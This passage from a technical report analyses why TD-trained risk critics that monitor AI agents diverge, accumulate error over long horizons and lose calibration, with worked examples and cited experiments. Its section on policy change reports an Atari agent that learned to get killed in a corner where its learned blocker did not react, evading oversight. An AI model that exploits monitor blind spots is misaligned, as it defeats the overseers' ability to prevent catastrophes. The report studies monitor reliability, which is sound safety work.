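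With a million samples added from one of four worse policies, the typical error exceeded 1,000 in nine of the 24 combinations of task and policy. One of those nine was in the pole-balancing task, where true values averaged about 90. Only five of the 24 had an error smaller than the true difference in value between the agent's policy and the worse one. Least-squares TD, which solves the equation directly, deteriorated less. On the walking task, its error rose from 14 to 68 as random data were added, while true values were about 340.

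The experiments' conditions were favourable. At least a third of the data came from the policy being evaluated, and the features came from a network trained on the same task. Wang and colleagues also chose the regularisation strength that gave the smallest true error, which a developer with only stored data could not do. General-purpose language-model features would probably be less suited to predicting failures. The experiments didn't test this, and they measured rewards rather than rare catastrophes.

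Estimates can diverge even with good coverage. In a synthetic test with $\gamma = 0.99$, the data covered every direction of the feature space and the model could represent the true values exactly, yet the error grew exponentially. One sufficient condition for stability is that the model can also represent every intermediate set of targets. The two-state model can represent the final answer of zero, but not the intermediate targets. For any nonzero $w$, both states have the same target, $2\gamma w$, but the model always gives state 2 twice the estimate of state 1.

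### How much mismatch training tolerates

Recent theory puts numbers on how far the data may depart from the policy. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, compare, for each pair of neighbouring states, how much likelier a move is in one direction than in the other. If this ratio differs between the data and the policy by at most a factor $c$, ordinary TD converges whenever

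$$\gamma < \frac{2}{c+1}$$

On-policy data have $c = 1$, which allows any discount factor below 1. The mismatch can be as high as 1.86 with a discount factor of 0.7, but only 1.02 with 0.99. Wang and colleagues' condition for fitted Q-iteration is similarly strict. The features one step later can be more spread out than those in the data, but only by a factor of less than $1/\gamma^2$, which is again about 1.02 at a discount factor of 0.99.

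Training can still converge beyond these limits, since both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Overmars and colleagues also assume that the system can reverse every move, which rules out states it can never leave. Their result therefore doesn't directly cover catastrophes, which are usually irreversible.

### What the remedies do to the estimates

A remedy can stop the divergence and still leave a useless estimate. Suppose that state 2 now fails with probability 0.01 at every step, and otherwise stays where it is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true discounted risk is close to 50% in both states. A model that estimates $w$ and $2w$ can't match that, but it could come reasonably close. The table shows where each method ends up if the data contain both states equally often, except in the on-policy row:

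| Method | Estimate for state 1 | Estimate for state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True discounted risk | 49% | 50% |
| Closest fit the model allows | 30% | 59% |
| TD with on-policy data | 33% | 66% |
| One-step TD, with or without a target network | diverges | diverges |
| Gradient TD or least-squares TD | −2% | −4% |
| One-step TD with a weight penalty of 1 | 2% | 4% |
| Emphatic TD | 28% | 57% |
| 10-step TD | 345% | 691% |
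| 50-step TD | 34% | 67% |

A target network is an older copy of the critic that supplies the targets. In the original example without failures, training against a fixed copy until the fit is complete multiplies $w$ by $1.2\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $w$ grows by about 19% each time the program refreshes the copy. Starting from $w = 0.01$, the estimate for state 2 passes 100% after 23 refreshes. Van Hasselt and colleagues used 2,500 steps between refreshes in their Atari experiments. At that rate, 23 refreshes would take more than 57,000 steps, so a short test might not reveal the divergence.

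Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that a target network stabilizes the updates without changing their fixed point. But this stabilizing effect isn't guaranteed. Wu (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proves that fitted Q-iteration can fail to converge in cases where ordinary TD converges. A target network that is very rarely refreshed behaves much like fitted Q-iteration, so refreshing it less often may not always help. In the Atari experiments, though, target networks clearly reduced the number of impossible values.

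**Gradient TD** accounts for the fact that changing the weights also changes the target, which ordinary TD treats as a constant. It reduces the projected Bellman error, which is the part of the Bellman residual that the model can correct. With a linear model, it converges on off-policy data under mild conditions. But in the table it converges to a negative risk, because that is the only solution to its equation with these data.

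It also needs a second set of weights with its own step size. Learning a policy at the same time adds a third set of changing quantities, and *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) leaves the analysis of that combination open. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted in 2018 that few practitioners had adopted such methods.

**Emphatic TD** gives more weight to updates in states whose estimates are often used as targets. In the example without failures, it gives state 2 about 200 times the weight of state 1, which restores the balance that on-policy data would have. It does well in the table, where all the weights are known. In practice, a program has to compute the weights from the ratio of the current policy's probability of each recorded action to the old policy's. Overmars and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can have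 high variance.

**Longer returns.** *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) proves that TD with a linear model converges on off-policy data if it looks enough steps ahead before bootstrapping. Looking $n$ steps ahead multiplies the later estimate in the target by $\gamma^n$, which for large $n$ is small enough to offset any stretching by the model. In the example without failures, the average update becomes $\tfrac12(6\gamma^n - 5)w$, so stability requires at least 2 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$, 19 at 0.99 and 183 at 0.999.

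Here too, convergence alone does not guarantee a sensible estimate. Lim and Lee's bound on the remaining error becomes very large when $n$ is only just sufficient for convergence. In the table, 10 steps are just enough for convergence but give absurd estimates, while 50 steps give sensible ones.

Looking further ahead also brings back the noise that comes with counting. If the old policy chose actions with different probabilities from the current one, the program must multiply each target by the product of $n$ probability ratios. If the current policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, that product is about 32 after 19 steps and more than 100 trillion after 183, so a few recorded runs dominate the estimate.

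A strong enough penalty on large weights always stops the divergence in a linear model. But it works by pulling the weights towards zero, which in this model means underestimating the risk. With the penalty in the table, the estimates are 2% and 4% when the risk is about 50%.

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses how this and a weight penalty stabilise TD learning. The resulting method, PQN, performed very well in a wide range of tests without a target network or a large store of old transitions, and trained up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN on Atari. Not reusing old transitions also keeps the training data closer to the current policy. A critic that has to learn from archived accident records can't avoid old data, so PQN's results may not carry over to it.

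### Scores confined between 0 and 1

Many designers end a risk critic with a function that maps its output to between 0 and 1. The score then can't grow without limit, but the causes of the divergence remain. The Atari study and the pretrained-feature study both used unbounded linear outputs, so neither tested bounded ones. What follows is inferred from the two-state example.

In the version where neither state ever fails, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal sampling, suppose the program cuts off every output at 1. If $w$ starts above zero, it grows until the estimate for state 2 reaches the limit. Small changes in $w$ then no longer affect that estimate, so updates in state 2 stop correcting it. Updates in state 1 move $w$ to 0.99, and the critic ends up assigning risks of 99% and 100% to two safe states. If the program cuts off only the targets and not the outputs, $w$ settles at 0.594, and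 the critic gives state 1 a risk of 59%.

A developer would not be able to detect the problem from the training error. In the first case, the estimate for state 1 matches its target exactly, and the estimate for state 2 misses its target by only 0.01. A developer who saw a risk of 691% would know at once that something was wrong, but could mistake 99% for a confident warning.

The opposite limit is more dangerous. In the version where state 2 does fail, a negative starting weight gives both states an output of exactly 0 after the cut-off. Recorded failures can't raise this output, because small changes in $w$ don't affect it.

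Neural networks usually use a smooth S-shaped function, the sigmoid, instead of a hard cut-off, so learning slows down without stopping. With the squared error that most published critics use, each update is multiplied by $v(1-v)$, where $v$ is the current score. At a score of 0.001 or 0.999, this factor is 250 times smaller than at 0.5. A critic that has wrongly settled near zero would therefore learn very slowly from the few failures in its training data. Cross-entropy, the usual training error for yes-or-no predictions, removes this factor but not the feedback between an estimate and its target, so a critic trained with it could still settle on a wrong value.

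## Small errors that accumulate over a long horizon

A risk critic can be wrong by many times the true risk even after training has converged and every score is between 0 and 1. This can happen even if each estimate differs only slightly from the average of its successors' estimates, because the differences add up over a long episode. If the true risk is small, their total can be much larger than the risk itself.

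### Adding up the residuals

Take any estimate $\hat u$ that has the right values, 1 and 0, where episodes end. At every other state its Bellman residual is

$$\rho(s) = \hat u(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\hat u(s')$$

A positive residual means that the estimate is higher than the average of its successors' estimates. The true probabilities $u$ have no residual anywhere, so subtracting their equation from this one gives an equation for the error $e(s) = \hat u(s) - u(s)$:

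$$e(s) = \rho(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,e(s')$$

The error in a state is its own residual plus the average error one step later. That later error is again a residual plus the average error after one more step, and so on until the episode ends, where the error is zero. If the episode takes $T$ steps to end,

$$e(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \rho(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The error in the estimate at a state therefore equals the expected sum of the residuals from that state to the end of the trajectory. This holds exactly for any estimation method, as long as the expectation is over trajectories generated by the policy whose risk is being estimated.

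Suppose every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the true risk at the start is 0.001, and the residual is 0.0001 at every step. The estimate at the start is then 0.101, about a hundred times the true risk. Residuals of the opposite sign would push the estimate below zero, and a critic that can't output negative numbers would output a value near zero.

The average squared training error would rise by only about 1%, even though the estimate becomes a hundred times too high. Even a perfect critic has TD errors, because chance events raise and lower the risk during an episode. The expected squares of these errors add up to the variance of the outcome, $u(1-u)$, which is about 0.001 here, or an average of 0.000001 per step. The residual adds its square, 0.00000001, to that average.

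With a discount factor $\gamma$, the residual $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, and these weights add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This gives the usual bound:

$$|e(s)| \le \frac{\max|\rho|}{1-\gamma}$$

Without a discount, the expected number of remaining steps replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the error in the example from 0.1 to 0.01. But if the failures come at the end of the episode, it also reduces the correct score from 0.001 to about 0.00000004. In that case discounting makes the relative error much worse, because the correct score shrinks by a factor of about 23,000 while the error shrinks by a factor of only 10.

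### The same small mistake in every state

Episodes in the four-barrier plant are short, but the risk is low enough for small errors to matter. Suppose a learner puts the chance of losing another barrier at 0.09 in every state, when it is really 0.10, and then solves the fixed-point equation exactly. It gets 0.00087 for the risk from state 1 instead of 0.00122, which is 28.5% too low. The estimates agree perfectly with the learned step probabilities, but they have residuals under the true ones:

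| State | Expected visits from state 1 | Residual | Contribution to the error in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | −0.000097 | −0.000107 |
| 2 | 0.122 | −0.00098 | −0.000119 |
| 3 | 0.0122 | −0.0099 | −0.000121 |

The residual is about a hundred times larger in state 3 than in state 1, but the plant visits state 3 about a hundredth as often. Each state therefore contributes about a third of the error.

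In a plant with more barriers, the same mistake does more damage. Each extra state multiplies the estimate by another 0.89 or so. The table also shows what happens if the learner puts every upward probability at 0.11, and if each state has its own independent error, typically 0.01 in either direction:

| States between safety and catastrophe | Estimate ÷ true risk, all learned as 0.09 | Estimate ÷ true risk, all learned as 0.11 | Typical error with independent mistakes |
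|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.36 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 8.3 | about 50% |

With ten intermediate states, the systematic error makes the estimated risk 68% too low. Independent errors of the same size have about half the effect because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Their combined effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

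More data also reduces independent sampling errors. With ten intermediate states, keeping the error at 10% takes about 10,800 recorded steps per state, up from 3,100 in the original plant. Cheng and Weare's favourable result for rare events concerns errors of this kind. More data cannot correct a bias in the data itself, which can arise if the crew works more carefully while engineers are recording, or if a simulator makes every barrier slightly too reliable.

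In the 1,000-step example, independent residuals of typical size 0.0001 would partly cancel and add up to about 0.003 instead of 0.1, which is still three times the true risk. But neural networks can turn random errors into systematic ones, because similar states share weights and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Errors also don't cancel when a system spends most of an episode in one state, because it incurs the same residual on every visit.

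### Measured accumulation in deep networks

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, looked for this effect with a simple task they call a combination lock. It has between 256 and 4,096 states in a fixed order. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point at every step, so the correct value of a state is minus the number of steps left to the end.

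An experiment on the lock task compared two versions of DQN trained without a discount, one that bootstrapped after every step and one that bootstrapped after 64. Each had data that covered the task evenly for its own step length. Their TD errors were similar, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock, as expected when residuals add up over the steps. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target network updates helped little or not at all.

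Selection bias, as well as accumulation, may explain part of the gap. Some of this bias probably remains even with the double Q-learning that Park and colleagues used, and the one-step version picks the best-looking next action 64 times as often.

Park and colleagues also tested four much harder tasks with simulated robots: moving eight cubes, solving two versions of the "Lights Out" button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a large maze. The agents learned entirely from stored data, up to a billion transitions per task, which is about a thousand times the usual amount. To remove other obstacles, they gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and made sure the data covered the tasks well.

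The table gives average success rates with 100 million transitions. The first method looks 1 step ahead before bootstrapping. The second looks 25 or 50 steps ahead and is otherwise the same. SHARSA also looks several steps ahead, but adds a hierarchy in which one policy chooses an intermediate goal and another carries out the movements. Double SHARSA uses learned values at both levels.

| Task | One-step | Several-step | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
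|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 36% | 22% |
| Puzzle, 4×5 buttons | 19% | 71% | 96% | 94% |
| Puzzle, 4×6 buttons | 14% | 21% | 64% | 72% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 53% | 68% |

The one-step method scored only 16% on both puzzles even with ten times more data, a billion transitions in all. Park and colleagues tried nine other changes, including networks of up to 591 million parameters, a different architecture, ten value networks instead of two, and five times as much training. Some helped in the maze, but none worked as well across the tasks as looking further ahead or adding a hierarchy.

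These success rates are weaker evidence about value errors than the lock experiment, because a hierarchy also makes the policy easier to learn. On the cube task, a hierarchical policy that imitated the data without using value estimates succeeded 26% of the time, so most of SHARSA's gain there probably comes from the hierarchy. None of the tasks involved estimating the probability of a rare event, but the lock result matters for risk critics because a developer who looked only at the TD error would have rated the two learners about equal.

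### Long chains of thought

Language models now often write out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied what happens when developers train such models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each token, the small unit of text a model writes at each step, PPO uses a value model to predict the final reward. In their experiments on mathematics problems, the model earned 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and nothing for any earlier text.

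Developers usually start the value model as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score finished answers. A reward model tends to score unfinished text lower the earlier it breaks off, so the predicted value rises a little with almost every token, even when the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed. PPO scores each token by adding up the TD errors that follow it. Early tokens have more of these small rises ahead of them, so their scores are too high. The language model learned to favour early tokens, its answers became much shorter, and its accuracy fell.

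A second problem arose during training. PPO has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that blends bootstrapped targets of different lengths. At 1 the value model learns only from final outcomes, and below 1 an outcome $k$ tokens away has weight $\lambda^k$. With the usual value of 0.95, that weight is 0.6% at 100 tokens and practically zero at 1,000, so the early values depend almost entirely on later predictions.

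Yuan and colleagues fixed both problems by reducing bootstrapping. They first trained the value model on outcomes from a fixed policy, then kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the value model and below 1 for the policy. With a 32-billion-parameter model and equal context lengths, accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. With the initial value-model training but a shared $\lambda$, accuracy was 29.4%. *VAPO* (2025), a later training method for long reasoning, adopts both changes.

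The policy did worse without bootstrapping. Its accuracy was 29.4% when its own $\lambda$ was also 1, compared with 41.3% at 0.95. Yuan and colleagues conclude that noisy targets harm a value model less than they harm a policy.

This doesn't mean that a risk critic should also learn only from outcomes. A model that solves a fair share of its problems gets plenty of right and wrong answers to learn from, but if one episode in a thousand fails, a critic with $\lambda = 1$ is back to estimating risk by counting rare failures. The value model's error is still relevant, because a critic copied from a model that judges finished transcripts could start with a similar drift at every step.

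### When errors multiply

The residuals in the examples so far stay small. When a model shares weights between states, an error in later estimates can also enlarge the residuals of earlier ones, and the total error then grows exponentially with the horizon. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that no algorithm can avoid this growth in some problems.

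In the worst case, estimating a policy's value from stored data requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is true even when a linear model can represent the true values of every policy exactly and the data cover every direction of the feature space as evenly as possible. In ordinary supervised learning, these conditions guarantee accurate predictions from a modest amount of data.

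The proof uses a problem in which each step has one state that never appears in the data. Its value must be estimated from the recorded states, and the features make this estimate $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the average value of those states, where $d$ is the number of features. Recorded states one step earlier lead to the missing state, so the enlarged estimate and its enlarged error become part of their target. With eight features, the error doubles at every step. Over 20 steps, a useful estimate requires on the order of $4^{20}$ samples, or about a trillion.

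Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a version with random transitions and a reward only at the last step, which is closer to estimating a failure probability. These results are worst cases, and a real system need not behave this way. They do not contradict Cheng and Weare, who used a table, where each state has its own feature, so data that cover every feature also cover every state.

Two conditions prevent the exponential growth. The first, which also rules out divergence, is that the model can represent every intermediate set of targets. The second is that the data closely match the policy under evaluation. The match must be very close because the bound on the squared error multiplies together the mismatches from all the steps, so a factor of 1.01 per step becomes about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

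### Shorter chains and noisier targets

Looking $n$ steps ahead before bootstrapping divides the number of linked estimates by $n$. The table applies this to the earlier example, with 1,000 steps and a true risk of 0.001. It assumes that each link still has a residual of 0.0001 and that chance events affect the risk evenly throughout the episode.

| Steps before bootstrapping | Linked estimates | Accumulated error | Typical scatter of one target |
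|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 (counting) | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.032 |

With 50 steps, the accumulated error is still twice the true risk. Counting reduces it to a tenth of the risk, but reducing the scatter to the same level takes about 100,000 episodes. Off-policy data increase the scatter further. For a risk this small, no choice of $n$ gives an accurate estimate from few episodes unless the residuals are also much smaller.

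TD($\lambda$) blends targets as PPO does, with the same trade-off. Its targets bootstrap from $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps ahead on average, so $\lambda = 0.95$ gives about 20 steps. A hierarchy that makes decisions every 50 steps shortens the chain about as much as 50-step targets do. In both cases, the number of links still grows in proportion to episode length.

Several of the same researchers tried to remove that proportionality. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, estimate how quickly an agent can get from a state $s$ to a goal $g$ by splitting the journey at an intermediate state $w$:

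$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

Here $V$ is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps needed, so multiplying the values of the two halves adds their lengths. Repeated halving divides 1,000 steps into single steps in about ten rounds, whereas one-step TD needs 1,000 rounds. The method considers only intermediate states on the same recorded trajectory to limit selection bias.

With a billion transitions per task, Transitive RL succeeded 79% of the time in the humanoid maze, 97% on the smaller puzzle and 51% on the larger one. On the same tasks, one-step TD reached 3%, 19% and 13%, and a method that learned from complete recorded trajectories without bootstrapping reached 79%, 47% and 37%. Transitive RL also matched multi-step TD with the best number of steps for each task, without needing to tune that number.

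The rule assumes that each action has one possible result, which makes it unsuitable for estimating most failure probabilities. In *GTRL*, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) prove that when results are random, the exact update converges to the value of the luckiest route through the data. In their example, an action leads with equal probability to a state one step from the goal or to one ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is 0.938, but the update gives 0.980 even with more data, as if the agent always got the short route.

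If the "goal" is a catastrophe, the luckiest route is the one that reaches it fastest. In the four-barrier plant, with the same discount factor, the update would value state 1 at $0.99^3 = 0.97$ instead of the correct value of about 0.001, because three barriers can fail in a row.

Chowdhury and colleagues repair the rule by adding a one-step TD target, which averages over the possible next states. Where both targets exist, their method uses the larger. The method had the highest average success rate across 19 tasks, including some with random transitions. But the repaired rule again depends partly on one-step bootstrapping, and success at reaching goals doesn't show that the values are accurate probabilities.

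*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) instead changes the order of training, learning the values of short segments first and using them to build the values of longer ones. A long segment's target therefore doesn't depend on estimates the critic hasn't learned yet. This reduces the accumulation of error, but on its own it recovers only the values of the policy that collected the data. That limitation matters much less for a risk critic whose records come from the policy it monitors than for an agent trying to improve on its data.

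## Calibration and how it is lost over time

A limit of 5% works as intended only if about 5 in 100 of the cases that a risk critic scores at 5% fail. A critic can meet this condition at release and stop meeting it later, as the agent and its tasks change. The critic's alarms can also make it less calibrated, because an alarm changes what happens next and therefore the data for the next round of training.

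### The Brier score and its two parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Let $F$ be the forecast probability of failure, let $Y$ be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $\eta(F)$ be the share of runs with forecast $F$ that actually fail. The score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(F-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[(F-\eta(F))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(F)(1-\eta(F))\big]$$

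The first part measures miscalibration and is zero if every forecast matches the observed frequency. The second part measures how uninformative the forecast is, and is small if the forecast sorts runs into groups in which nearly all runs fail or nearly all succeed.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and all 50 are among 100 runs that show some warning sign:

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Uninformativeness | Brier score |
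|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every run | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 50% for the 100 runs with the sign, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10% for the 100 runs with the sign, 0% for the rest | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.041 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless to a monitor, because any limit would stop either every run or none. The 10% forecast has a better Brier score and ranks the runs as well as the 50% forecast does, but it would never raise an alarm with a limit of 20%.

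Researchers often measure ranking separately, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups forecasts into bands and averages the gap between the forecasts and the observed frequency in each band. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that such measures can give good scores to a predictor whose forecasts have collapsed to the average. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses a "Positive Brier" score that counts only overestimates of success, which are the dangerous errors for a risk monitor.

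The Brier score is a weak test when failures are rare. If one run in 1,000 fails, a constant forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000999, and a critic that always outputs zero scores 0.001.

### TD learning as a calibration method

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, apply the Brier score at each moment of an episode, comparing the forecast at step $t$ with the eventual outcome. Write $h_t$ for everything the forecaster knows at that step. The expected squared error of a forecast $f$ is

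$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2 \mid h_t] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h_t) + \big(f - P(Y=1 \mid h_t)\big)^2$$

The forecast affects only the last term, so the best forecast is the true probability given $h_t$. TD learning estimates this probability as an undiscounted value function, so it is a possible calibration method. This is not a reason to prefer TD to training on final outcomes, because both estimate the same function. Any advantage has to come from TD's less noisy targets, and only experiments can show whether the lower noise outweighs their bias.

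One method uses temporal-difference (TD) learning to train a small network to predict whether a robot will complete its task. The network's input is either the robot model's internal features or only the model's action probabilities. Those probabilities aren't usable as forecasts of success without training on outcomes. For example, a model trained to imitate people who open and close an empty gripper at random will spread its probability across both actions, although the gripper's position has no effect on success at that moment.

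The experiments covered four robot models, each of which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simulated benchmark had ten long tasks with 50 runs each. Two sets of recordings from real arms had 532 and 780 runs. The researchers repeated every test with 21 random seeds, each of which held out a different set of tasks. The table shows results on the held-out tasks for a recurrent network that reads internal features:

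| Robot model and setting | Runs that failed | Brier score, trained on outcomes | Brier score, TD | AUC, trained on outcomes | AUC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 18% | 0.172 | 0.097 | 65.0 | 82.9 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 9% | 0.162 | 0.100 | 68.1 | 64.3 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 48% | 0.255 | 0.218 | 69.0 | 65.1 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 40% | 0.148 | 0.163 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 54% | 0.213 | 0.153 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
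| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 50% | 0.288 | 0.215 | 56.7 | 68.4 |

TD improved the Brier score in five of six settings but the ranking in only three. The variation between seeds was often larger than the gain. For π0, the score of 0.172 had a standard deviation of 0.095, partly because some held-out tasks are harder than others. The comparison also favours TD somewhat, because Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tuned the TD version for a low Brier score and the other version for a high AUC.

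A simpler network that uses only the current moment gained little from TD. For OpenVLA in simulation, its AUC fell from 65.0 to 60.1 in a like-for-like comparison. An older training objective, whose outputs aren't probabilities, had reached 69.5. The strongest evidence for TD comes from the networks that take only action probabilities as input. TD improved both their Brier score and their AUC in all five settings where the researchers could test them.

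A useful baseline is a constant forecast of the overall failure rate $p$, which scores $p(1-p)$. That is about 0.25 for the robots that fail half the time, 0.146 for π0 and 0.085 for UniVLA. By this rough standard, the outcome-trained network in the table did worse than the constant forecast in four of the six settings, and the TD network did worse only for UniVLA. One possible reason is that the training gave extra weight to whichever outcome was rarer, which would make the predicted failure probability too high for a robot that succeeds 91% of the time.

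Failures were common in all these data. If only one run in 1,000 failed, a training set of 210 runs, the size used in simulation, would contain no failures about 81% of the time. The results therefore support using TD to calibrate forecasts of ordinary failures, but they do not show how well it works for catastrophes.

### Bellman calibration

Checking calibration against outcomes means waiting for episodes to end. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only single steps. Let $R$ be 1 on entering failure and 0 otherwise. A critic $\hat v$ is Bellman calibrated if, for every score $x$ that it gives,

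$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R + \gamma\,\hat v(S') \mid \hat v(S) = x\big] = x$$

Under Bellman calibration, the states with a score of 5% must have discounted scores that average 5% one step later, with any failure counted as 1. The fixed-point equation requires this agreement in every state, whereas Bellman calibration allows the residuals of individual states to cancel, as long as they average zero among states with the same score.

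Van der Laan and Kallus also give a way to repair a critic that fails the check:

1. Keep the critic fixed and sort recorded states into bins by their original scores.
2. In each bin, average the one-step targets, using the current scores for the next states.
3. Make that average the new score for the whole bin.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the scores settle.

This amounts to solving the fixed-point equation for a small table with one row per bin. This table can represent every intermediate set of targets, so the guarantee holds even if the original critic can't represent them. With $B$ bins and $n$ recorded transitions, the calibration error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{(B/n)\log(n/B)}$, and this rate doesn't get worse with a longer horizon. Off-policy data add a further error unless the analyst either knows how to reweight the recorded actions or can predict the one-step targets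 accurately.

Accuracy is harder to guarantee than calibration. The critic's typical error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{calibration error} + \text{error of the best forecast based only on the original score}\big)$$

The factor $C$ is 1 if the data match the policy's long-run distribution, and it grows as the policy moves towards states the data rarely include. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction multiplies both errors by at least 100. The theory doesn't cover a discount factor of 1.

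Recalibration can't recover information that the original score has lost. Suppose a critic for the four-barrier plant gives states 2 and 3 the same score, although their true risks are 1.2% and 11.1%. Both states land in one bin and must keep a common score. Without a discount, the procedure gives these results:

| Data | New score for states 2 and 3 | New score for state 1 (true risk 0.12%) |
|---|---|---|
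| States 1, 2 and 3 equally often | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary episodes from state 1 | 1.2% | 0.12% |

With evenly spread data, the scores for states 1 and 2 are nine times too high. With ordinary episodes, the score for state 3 is nine times too low. Both sets of scores are exactly Bellman calibrated for their own data, but this does not guarantee that they are calibrated in the ordinary sense. In ordinary episodes, 2.1% of visits to states 2 and 3 end in catastrophe, not 1.2%.

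An experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had similar results. Van der Laan and Kallus trained critics for 11 policies on 20 random splits of the data. Their recommended version of the procedure, which chooses the bins from the data, cut the Bellman calibration error by 21–23%, but the average squared Bellman error stayed the same and the error in the estimated total reward fell by only about 2%.

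### When the monitored policy changes

A failure probability depends on the agent's policy, so updating the agent can make an unchanged critic wrong. Park, Greenewald and colleagues found support for this in process reward models, which score a language model's partly finished solutions. Developers often read the score as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer, but that probability depends on which model is writing, and the scorer doesn't receive this information. The researchers estimated the true probabilities by having each model finish the same partial solution many times. Even the best scorers were too optimistic, especially for weaker models and for harder problems unlike those in the scorers' training data.

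A robot's failure detector can be poorly calibrated when its alarm threshold is set using another policy's data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold comes from about 50 successful runs of the robot in each simulated setting. To avoid these extra runs, the researchers also tried setting the threshold from the demonstrations used to train the robot. False alarms rose significantly because the robot's own successful movements differed from the demonstrations.

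An agent that keeps learning can also discover where its monitor is weak. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a "blocker" network to imitate the person. In Road Runner, a chase game, they defined losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. The agent can score more points by dying at the right time, because it then replays part of an easy level. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker didn't react, and the death rate rose almost to the rate without oversight.

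In Pong, the blocker stopped every catastrophe for several agents, including one previously rewarded for causing them. A catastrophe there meant that the paddle came too close to the bottom of the screen. Whether the next move will bring it too close hardly depends on the policy. A critic that predicts catastrophes hundreds of steps ahead has to account for everything the agent will do in between, so a policy update should affect it more.

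*ActProbe* (2026) gives some evidence that failure predictions can stay informative while training changes the policy. Its network predicts failure from the movements a robot model outputs. When these predictions were used in further training, the robot needed about a third as many practice interactions. But the faster training doesn't show that the predictions stayed calibrated, with failures occurring about 5% of the time when the network predicted a 5% chance.

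Using a critic to choose actions can change the agent's policy. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had OpenVLA choose among ten candidate movements by predicted success, and its average success rate on three unseen tasks rose to 55%, well above the unaided robot's. A forecast that was accurate for the unaided robot would then have been too pessimistic. The chosen movement's score is also subject to the selection bias described earlier, which tends to make it too high.

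None of these studies measured the calibration of a bootstrapped risk critic before and after an update to the policy it monitors. There is a strong argument that an update can spoil calibration, because it changes the probability being estimated, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### When the situations change

The policy can stay the same while its tasks or surroundings change. In all six settings of the robot experiments, the TD-trained recurrent network's Brier score was 11% to 59% worse on held-out tasks than on familiar ones. Not all of this difference is lost calibration, because the Brier score also rises when outcomes are harder to predict.

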